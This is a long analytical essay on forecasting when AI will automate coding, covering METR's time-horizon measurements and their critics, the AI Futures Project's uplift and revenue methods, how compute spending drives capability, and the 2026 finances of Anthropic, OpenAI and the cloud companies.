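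Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Above half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means some of the past growth in time horizons was easier than it looked, but today's models have time horizons far longer than half an hour.

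Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a harsher criticism by comparing the chart with real work, using data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. One extrapolation from METR's chart implies that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September, meaning they would succeed four times out of five on tasks of that length. From the companies' data, Naam estimated horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When he matched the models more carefully, the gap shrank, but the extrapolated horizons were still 33 and 41 times too long.

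Even the smaller gap is enormous. Some of it probably comes from the extrapolation, which METR didn't make. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, which could matter a lot when the threshold is 80% success. If one request in five is impossible or too badly explained for anybody to do, even a perfect AI would barely reach 80% on tasks of any length. He also didn't have comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. Still, his numbers are a strong reason not to take "27 hours" to mean that an AI can do most three-day office jobs.

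### Three ways to date an Automated Coder

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project was forecasting an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder (AI good enough to replace a company's programmers). In each of its three methods, it tracked a quantity that rises as AI improves, guessed what level would mark the Automated Coder's arrival, and worked out how long AI would take to reach that level.

The group's original method depends on the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, which nobody knows. Lifland and colleagues aren't even sure that any finite horizon would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one year (at 80% success) because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he was using.

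The shape of the curve matters even more. An AGI could presumably do tasks of any length, so at some point the horizon should start to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Nobody has much data on how quickly that would happen. According to METR's author, changing the parameter that controls it in the group's model can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

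**Coding uplift.** Uplift is how many times faster programmers at an AI company work because of AI, and it is the method the group likes best. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method follows the gain, (uplift − 1), and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

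log2(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. If the gain doubled every 3.5 months, the same growth would take about 15 months and the date would be November 2027. Other inputs that the group discusses would move it further:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
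| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

None of the three inputs is a direct measurement. The uplift of 2 is Kokotajlo's judgment, and it falls between the 1.04 to 1.2 that METR found in an experiment and the average of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join an experiment in which they might have to work without it. Staff at an AI company probably overestimate the uplift.

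The doubling time is also based on reports from Anthropic's staff. The uplift they reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than Anthropic's usual trend predicted. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for two other researchers whose "subjective sense" was that uplift was growing more slowly.

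If employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time. But the 1.25 was the median among people selected because they used Anthropic's coding tool the most, and the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey. Some of the apparent growth could come from these differences between the surveys.

The target of 20 is also a guess. The group's full model gives 32, which Kokotajlo lowered to 20 because the model doesn't account for the possibility that companies will use AI inefficiently on some coding tasks. But the range is fairly narrow, and raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months to the forecast, whereas with time horizons the forecasters can't agree whether the target exists.

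METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot had only one task and no group without AI, so the 1.8 can't be used directly in the formula. A series of such experiments could provide better evidence of how quickly uplift grows, without relying on staff to estimate their own productivity.

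**Revenue.** This method assumes that customers pay more for more capable AI. The group measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The leading company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The group assumed revenue growth would slow to five- to sevenfold a year, then guessed how much a company would earn when it first built an Automated Coder. At sixfold growth a year, getting that amount wrong by a factor of two moves the date by almost five months.

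Revenue is easy to observe, which is an advantage over staff surveys. But it also depends on profit margins and on the share of compute a company uses to serve customers, so revenue could rise quickly without AI becoming much better at programming.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking. He had guessed the inputs without first working out what dates they would give, and became slightly more confident when the dates agreed. The obvious weakness is that the inputs were his own guesses.

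The same person chose the inputs for all three methods, working from the same general sense of how fast AI was moving. AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have unknowingly favoured their existing views, and that Eli Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

The forecasters then adjusted the results by hand. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier, while Lifland moved his later because models usually have undiscovered mistakes and good training data may run short. For a similar milestone, an earlier model had given December 2028 when Lifland's own median was 2030, and he now thinks 2030 was closer. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he thought overconfident and cut to 60%. Their final medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and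 January 2030 for Lifland.

### What the group did in November

METR's report on Anthropic didn't fit the August model. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November. The group responded with several simpler calculations of when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

- Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to work on, gives July or September 2027.
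- Extending the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's own graph of how much of its research and development AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the rise in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives July or December 2027, depending on how far one trusts the staff reports.
- A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson gives some time in 2027, on the condition that better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

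The group also went back to its full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median date in those futures was February 2027. When the group also required the speed-up to have been small in May, the dates were later.

The first three calculations leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, so their dates could be too late. But several inputs come from Anthropic or its staff, and if Anthropic is too optimistic about itself, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

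### How the dates moved, and how *AI 2027* scored

A year earlier, the same people were instead moving their dates later. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it. The medians had slipped past 2027 by publication, and they moved later still that year. Greenblatt's August 2025 post suggests why. He had seen reasonable arguments that models would reach an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours.

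Then progress sped up:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April the forecasters cited METR's improved set of tasks and the results of new models, which persuaded Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to 4. Lifland's August date is almost the same as his original one, since his median for the slightly harder "superhuman coder" was 2030 when *AI 2027* came out. Readers shouldn't treat the latest median as settled when it has moved by two years in each direction within eighteen months, though forecasters are right to change their minds with the evidence.

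The group has also graded *AI 2027* against what happened. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress had been slower overall than the scenario predicted, but not on every measure. The scenario predicted that by mid-2025 AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Uplift was well below the prediction, mainly because the forecasters lowered their estimate of how useful AI already was when the scenario began.

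By August they put overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They counted public attention to AI as their biggest numerical miss. The scenario had also described China merging its AI projects into a national effort in mid-2026, which hadn't happened. They calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 if it continued at 60%.

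That is a respectable score for such a detailed prediction, but it mostly reflects the easier parts, such as revenue and benchmarks in 2025. It is weak evidence for the scenario's most dramatic claims, which concern what happens after AI automates coding.

### Forecasts for the fastest feasible pace

In August the group also clarified what its dates mean. Its supplementary documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, such as government intervention. But the forecasters hadn't thought much about slowdowns, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided that their future forecasts would assume development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", which they considered more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

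This makes the new forecasts easier to interpret but harder to compare with the older ones, because nobody can say exactly which condition the older ones depended on.

The assumption about spending is in the model's inputs, which include how quickly compute will grow, and not in the condition. In August the model still used inputs from the previous December, and Halstead noted that he had since come to expect companies to spend more.

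## How does money turn into more capable AI, and how much delay would less money bring?

The forecasts of late 2026 rarely mention funding, but they depend on it. Anyone who extends a recent trend in AI progress assumes that companies will keep raising their spending about as fast as they did during that trend. If spending grows more slowly, human-level AI would arrive later than the trend suggests. The length of the delay depends mostly on whether researchers can keep finding better methods without a growing supply of compute.

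### From dollars to compute

Salaries made up 86% of Goertzel's 2010 budget. Today most of the money goes to computing. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 spending at about $9.7 billion, based on press reports of the company's own projections. That includes $4.1 billion for research and development compute and $2.7 billion for compute to serve customers, which leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

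Companies like Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud providers, who pay to build the data centres. A typical data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Compute grows for two reasons, and their effects multiply:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

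Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives figures for both. The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year:

1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2

So the industry should be adding a bit more than twice as much compute each year as it did the year before. Epoch AI finds slightly faster growth, with quarterly additions increasing by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023.

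The leading companies have grown faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

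More money doesn't always buy proportionally more compute. In the first months of 2026, strong demand raised the hourly price of renting a chip by about 30%, enough to cancel a normal year's improvement in compute per dollar.

### From compute to capability

A company divides its compute between training new models, running experiments and serving customers. Training raises capability directly, while experiments raise it indirectly by showing researchers which methods get more out of the same compute. Serving customers brings in revenue to pay for more compute.

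AI companies use most of their research and development compute for experiments, not training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in one calculation that training takes only a tenth of it.

Experiments also need people to think of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of progress in methods is proportional to:

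(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a company doubles both its compute and its number of researchers, it makes progress twice as fast. If it doubles only the compute, progress is 2^0.45 times as fast, or about 37% faster. The exponent is a rough estimate, but it shows why a donor who paid for only chips or only researchers would get a poor return.

The extra training compute and the better methods both raise effective compute, and models with more effective compute tend to be more capable. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes this scaling as the key to AI progress, but acknowledges that new methods and data also matter.

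### How the price of AGI went from millions to billions

Within about two years, OpenAI's founders changed their minds about how much money they would need. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million when they were setting up the non-profit in late 2015. Elon Musk thought that figure would make them sound hopeless, so he suggested announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everybody else, according to OpenAI (2024).

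At first, OpenAI's founders weren't sure that they needed huge computers. In February 2016 co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, which come from top people, and that massive clusters of computers "play a less important role". Many of the researchers at AGI-09 would have agreed. By July 2017 Sutskever was writing that no amount of cleverness would produce AGI if the computers were too slow. OpenAI (2024) released both emails during its legal fight with Musk.

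In a June 2017 email, Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. He wrote that a company with lots of chips used to be able to run more experiments than a university, but not bigger ones, so the university could still compete. Then several groups worked out how to use hundreds of chips for a single experiment, so a lab with enough money could run experiments 100 times larger than one machine could handle, an advantage that a few clever people without those chips couldn't make up for.

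His immediate request was only to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million plus $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. But he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that, and thought AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

That estimate now looks low. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure every quarter, though some of that is for serving customers. The estimate may have been low partly because Sutskever expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. Four years of that would multiply speed by 10,000. Speed isn't the same as compute per dollar, but four years of the 30% annual improvement that Epoch AI reports would multiply compute per dollar by less than three.

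The founders then had to find the billions. They considered selling digital tokens, as Goertzel's SingularityNET had just done, but dropped the idea, which Musk thought would destroy their credibility. The forecast of AGI within a decade was helping to raise the money it depended on. In January 2018 Brockman reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might happen within ten years, and that these people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

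Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he told the others that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company, controlled by the non-profit, that could offer investors a limited profit in return for their money. OpenAI chose which emails to publish and had an interest in how Musk came across. The sums in the emails are more trustworthy, because the founders wrote them down at the time.

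### Spending as an input to the date

If AGI needs a great deal of compute, its date depends on when somebody will be able and willing to pay for it. Ajeya Cotra built a model around this idea in 2020. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) summarises it, she estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, and separately how much researchers would improve their methods. Her model also needed a forecast of willingness to spend, meaning how much a company would pay for the computation. For each year, one can then calculate:

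affordable effective compute = spending × compute per dollar × efficiency of methods

In Cotra's forecast, AGI becomes affordable in the year when the computing power a developer can afford exceeds the amount needed to train it. Her median estimate for that year was 2050. Someone who accepts all her assumptions about brains and computers but expects investors to spend less would get a later date.

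A later model by Tom Davidson started from the same kind of requirement and gave a date of 2040. Compute and methods then improved faster than he had expected, and updating the model with the newer figures moved its median about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

An invented example shows how much spending matters. Suppose that AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, that chips give 30% more compute per dollar each year, and that methods become 3.5 times as efficient each year. The last figure is Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of recent progress, which is very uncertain, with a range from about 2 to 37. If spending triples every year, effective compute grows about 13.7-fold a year (3 × 1.3 × 3.5) and reaches the target in 2.6 years. If spending stays at today's level, it takes 4.6 years.

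That is a short delay for ending all growth in AI spending. But the calculation assumes that methods improve every year regardless of the budget. If researchers find better methods by running experiments on expensive chips, the delay is much longer.

### When better methods also need compute

Whitfill and colleagues work out what happens in that case. They start from two trends between 2019 and 2025. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's compute for research and development also grew exponentially. The argument has four steps.

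1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods. When two things multiply, their exponential growth rates add, so effective compute grows at the rate of training compute plus the rate of methods.

2. Methods improve through experiments, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Write A for the efficiency of methods and E for experimental compute. The growth rate of A is then proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β, where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the top of that fraction grows faster than the bottom, progress speeds up until the bottom catches up. If the bottom grows faster, progress slows. It settles down when both grow at the same rate:

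   growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

   For OpenAI, they use an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β, so methods improve almost as fast as experimental compute grows.

3. Suppose a company always gives the same shares of its compute to training and experiments. Both then grow at the rate of its total research compute, g, and effective compute grows at (1 + 0.95) × g.

4. Horizons and compute have both grown steadily. That fits a rule in which each 1% of extra effective compute lengthens the horizon by a fixed percentage, which they estimate at about 0.45%. Therefore:

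   growth of time horizon ≈ 0.45 × 1.95 × g ≈ 0.9 × g

Growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so halving compute growth also halves time horizon growth. This proportionality matters more than the exact multiplier. A company that cuts its compute growth loses some training compute as well as the better methods its experiments would have found.

The invented example comes out very differently on this assumption:

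| Spending | Years to 1,000 times the effective compute if methods improve regardless | Years if methods depend on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Grows 70% a year | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Stays flat | 4.6 | 13.5 |

When spending is tripling, it makes no difference which assumption is right. The leading companies have been in roughly this situation, so we can't learn much from their recent record about how AI would progress on a flat budget.

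Whitfill and colleagues did look for evidence elsewhere, in two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same methods but differ in training compute. Within each family, the time horizon should rise by a fixed percentage for each 1% of extra compute, and it roughly did. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. This supports the fourth step, but two families is a small sample, and the gains seemed to level off a little in the largest models.

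The second step, which causes most of the delay, has weaker support because anything else that grew steadily from 2019 to 2025 would fit the trend in horizons as well as compute does. Staff numbers are an obvious candidate, since OpenAI's headcount has been growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Whitfill and colleagues considered the case where methods depend on both researchers and compute. If hiring carried on as before, halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so on their figures the extra researchers would offset little of the slowdown.

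### How long the delay would be

They then applied the result to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that forecast, compute keeps growing at about its old rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. AI would succeed at half of one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% of them seven years later than the trend suggests.

The more demanding target is delayed longer because more of the progress towards it falls in the slow years. One-week tasks at 50% would be only two years late, or seven if the levelling-off in the largest models is real. Whitfill and colleagues offer the projection mainly as an illustration, and companies' spending plans have been changing quickly.

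On METR's latest trend, AI is 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months, away from succeeding at month-long software tasks half the time. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes 7.2 months instead of 3.6:

2.6 × 7.2 months ≈ 19 months

"Halves" here refers to the exponential rate. A company whose compute used to quadruple every year would now double it every year, so growth that used to take one year would take two. The company would still be expanding very fast by normal standards, but AI that can do month-long tasks would arrive nine or ten months late.

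A single budget cut delays progress less than slower growth does, because slower growth adds to the delay every year. If compute quadruples every year, a company that loses half of its compute falls six months behind and stays there, as long as the rest keeps quadrupling. Even losing nine-tenths would put it only about 20 months behind.

There is good reason to doubt the 19-month figure. Horizons used to double every seven months and now double about twice as fast. If compute explained all of this growth, and the old ratio between the two growth rates still held, a company's compute would be growing about 15-fold a year instead of fourfold. OpenAI's compute has grown much more slowly than that, and in May Epoch AI expected roughly another fourfold increase in 2026.

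So something else must have helped. Companies may have gained a lot by moving compute into reinforcement learning, which had used very little of it, but they can't keep doing that forever. If that explains the speed-up, horizons would again track compute once the shift ended, but starting from a pace slower than 3.6 months. If the speed-up came instead from ideas that needed little compute, a spending slowdown would cause less delay than the formula predicts.

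AI may also have caused some of the speed-up by helping with research. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately leave this out and assume that researchers, human or AI, are never the main limit on progress. This assumption rules out a feedback loop in which AI improves itself without more compute, so their forecast would no longer apply if such a loop began.

But AI that helps with research can also make compute more valuable. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli replies that a company with more productive researchers has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. After accounting for that, he puts AI's share below half.

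The delay from flat spending probably lies between the two columns of the table, because some improvements in methods need huge experiments while others need little more than a good idea. The second column seems closer to how the leading companies work today, given how much of their compute they use for experiments, but help from AI with research could move the delay back towards the first column's estimate.

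### Why AI gets cheaper while new levels get more expensive

The bills are rising even though the cost of any given level of performance is falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

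Other measurements show prices falling more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at a factor of five to ten each year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that advertised prices, adjusted for model quality, only halved each year, and that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and buyers pay for all of it. This extra text cancelled out the lower price per word.

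These results are compatible, because Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest model that could match an old score, while Zhu tracked the cost of getting work done with the models people buy. Zhu's estimate of the yearly price change also depends on the choice of tests. It shifted by about two-thirds when he dropped those whose answers might have leaked into the training data, though the ranking of models hardly changed.

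Even the 13-fold figure covers only the price of using an ability that a company has already developed, not the cost of the failed experiments, the training run or the researchers. While the price of matching an old score was falling 13-fold each year, Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold. *The Price of Progress* also finds that much of the progress on benchmarks required models that cost more to run.

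The fall in prices therefore doesn't mean that if AGI would cost $100 billion to develop today, it will cost under $8 billion next year. Part of the fall comes from better methods and chips, which also make new models cheaper to develop. But part of it comes from competition, and small, cheap models are often trained on the outputs of large, expensive ones, neither of which helps the first company to reach a new level of capability.

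The falling price matters more for what happens after AGI arrives. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of achieving a score falls fastest just after AI first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and that two years later it is falling less than fivefold a year. If the first AI able to do a scientist's job cost $1,000 an hour to run, few employers would want it. At the average rate of decline, it would cost about $77 an hour a year later and $6 an hour the year after that. A forecaster who defines AGI by what it can do could therefore give a date for it a year or two earlier than one who defines it by whether companies would hire it, even if they agree about the technology.

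Cheap AI also helps projects with small budgets. A team with Goertzel's $5 million a year can now rent programming help that was not available at any price in 2010. But that help exists only because other companies spent billions developing the models. If those companies stopped, the team could still rent existing abilities at falling prices, but it would get few new ones.

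## Can the spending that today's forecasts assume be kept up?

Forecasts that extend recent trends depend on AI companies continuing to increase their spending, which is much harder than holding it at today's level. The world now spends close to 1% of its output on AI data centres and could probably sustain that for a long time. But OpenAI has been multiplying its compute about fourfold a year. The leading companies can probably pay for one more tenfold increase in compute, which would take them to 2028 at that pace. They can't pay for another immediately afterwards unless AI starts earning trillions of dollars a year.

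### How much companies spend in 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026) adds up their accounts in *Follow the CAPEX* and puts their plans for the full year at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion planned in January. He expects the four to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027.

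Some of that spending isn't for AI. Amazon, for example, spent $78.7 billion in the quarter, but only $51.1 billion of it went to its cloud business. But many other companies also build data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts worldwide spending on data centres this year at almost $1 trillion, including government spending.

Adding up the industry's accounts gives a much bigger number than that, because it counts the same money more than once. Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into an AI company, which pays it to a cloud company, which spends it on Nvidia's chips. The investment, the AI company's compute bill, the cloud company's capital spending and Nvidia's sales add up to $4 billion, but the money bought only $1 billion worth of chips.

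Xinhua reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion for Nvidia in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). That revenue overlaps heavily with the cloud companies' $210 billion. The $50 billion that OpenAI's president expected his company to spend on compute in 2026 is mostly rent, which helps cloud companies recover what they have already spent. It's safest to count the spending on each data centre once, when somebody builds it.

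### Where the money comes from

Customers ultimately have to pay for this spending, because lenders and shareholders want their money back. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. This revenue would dry up if new models disappointed customers, or if cheaper models became good enough for most work.

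The cloud companies have paid for much of the building with profits from their older businesses, and little of that money is left over. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the past year from $209 billion the year before. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. Google's $9.1 billion shortfall slightly overstates the strain because part of it came from a European fine and from building up inventory for its chip sales. But from now on, these companies can raise their spending only as fast as their profits grow, unless they use outside money.

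AI companies are already using a lot of outside funding. Morgan Stanley expects nearly $3 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure through 2028 and thinks about half will have to come from outside the companies, Fortune (2026) reported in August. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites an earlier version of the projection, in which about $800 billion comes from private credit funds, which lend without going through a bank.

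Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how such a loan works. Anthropic wanted more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips but didn't have $35 billion to buy them.

1. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a new company that exists only to buy the chips.
2. Anthropic agreed to lease the chips from that company for five years, and its payments go to the investors.
3. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can have the chips sold.
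4. If the sale doesn't raise enough, Broadcom, which helps to make the chips, covers most of the shortfall on $30 billion of the debt.

Most of the investors with Broadcom's protection get 5.75% interest, while those without it, who lent $4.5 billion, get 8.5%. The gap of 2.75 percentage points comes to $660 million a year on the $24 billion that pays 5.75%. This overstates what Broadcom's promise is worth, because the unprotected investors are also repaid last.

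Lenders also put up about $15.2 billion for five data centres, with Google covering part of the risk. Anthropic announced its building plans when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year, and much of the money arrived before revenue took off. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, which seems right for the next year or two. But if demand for AI fell sharply, Broadcom and Google would have to pay out just as their own chip sales were falling, so their guarantees might be worth less when lenders needed them.

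Companies can also sell shares, as long as investors expect growth. Governments help too, so far mostly through tax exemptions. Epoch AI assumes no sales tax in its model of data centre costs because most US states exempt the equipment. OpenAI has suggested federal support, which Brookings compares with the government's support for railroads in the 19th century. Such support would depend on voters, who might reasonably ask why they should carry the risk for companies worth more than a trillion dollars.

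### Anthropic's accounts and OpenAI's

Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030.

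However, growth was slowing. In *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) compares the quarterly revenues that newspapers had reported: $4.8 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion. Growth fell from 141% to 45%, though 45% in three months would still be extraordinary for almost any other company. He calculates that revenue hardly grew between July and September, and You and Bye's figures fit that. They cite a report that Anthropic was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year by the end of July, and $17 billion a quarter is only $68 billion a year.

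Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit the quarter before. Expensive short-term contracts explain the loss. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. At 48%, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less and made an operating profit of more than $1 billion. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, which Fortune attributes mainly to an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Rubio-Licht blames computing costs for the net loss, but the whole compute bill was less than half of it.

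Can Anthropic meet its commitments? Spread evenly from the end of September 2026 to the end of 2030, the $448 billion comes to:

$448 billion ÷ 4.25 years ≈ $105 billion a year

That is about one and a half times Anthropic's current revenue. If the commitments took up 58% of revenue, as compute did last quarter, revenue would have to average about $180 billion a year. Growth of 50% a year would be enough, and Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly that much in a single quarter. But its revenue is "primarily consumption-based", and much of it comes without long-term contracts, so those customers can leave at short notice even though Anthropic's commitments run for years.

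Even these commitments are far too small for the growth that many forecasts assume. If Anthropic's compute spending keeps growing fourfold a year, the rate You found, it will rise from nearly $40 billion a year to $640 billion in two years. The commitments average $105 billion. Anthropic will presumably sign more contracts, but nobody has yet agreed to fund continued growth at that rate.

The flotation raised about $81 billion, the most in history. That would cover two years of compute at the current rate of spending, or less than two months at $640 billion a year. On December 4 the shares stood 45% above the offer price, so the slower growth doesn't seem to have deterred investors.

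They have been much less keen on OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, puts the company's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below plan. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), OpenAI had expected at least $70 billion by the end of the year. It now expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast in January, and another $40 billion in 2027. It cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised only about $11 billion by early November. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts its latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion, more than twenty times Anthropic's.

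| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual rate of revenue | About $68 billion (third quarter) | About $50 billion (end of November) |
| Recent growth | 47% in the third quarter | None in two months, after 50% in the third quarter |
| Latest quarterly operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Latest fundraising | $81 billion | About $11 billion of a planned $20 billion |

A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last about three years at the expected rate. OpenAI's revenue figures are less reliable than Anthropic's, since they come from leaks and OpenAI won't explain how it calculates its annual rate. Two flat months might only mean that customers went to a competitor, and a forecast of AGI depends much more on whether customers keep paying more in total than on which company they pay.

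### What another tenfold rise in compute would cost

Other published estimates of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre are close to Epoch AI's $38 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $8.2 billion for 200 megawatts works out at $41 billion per gigawatt. An older Epoch AI estimate is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt for the whole site. The second figure is lower because the site's total power also includes cooling and other overheads.

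Some analysts expect Anthropic and OpenAI to have 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Take one company with 5 gigawatts. With today's chips, ten times the compute needs 50 gigawatts, so the company or its landlords must build 45 more:

45 × $38 billion ≈ $1.7 trillion

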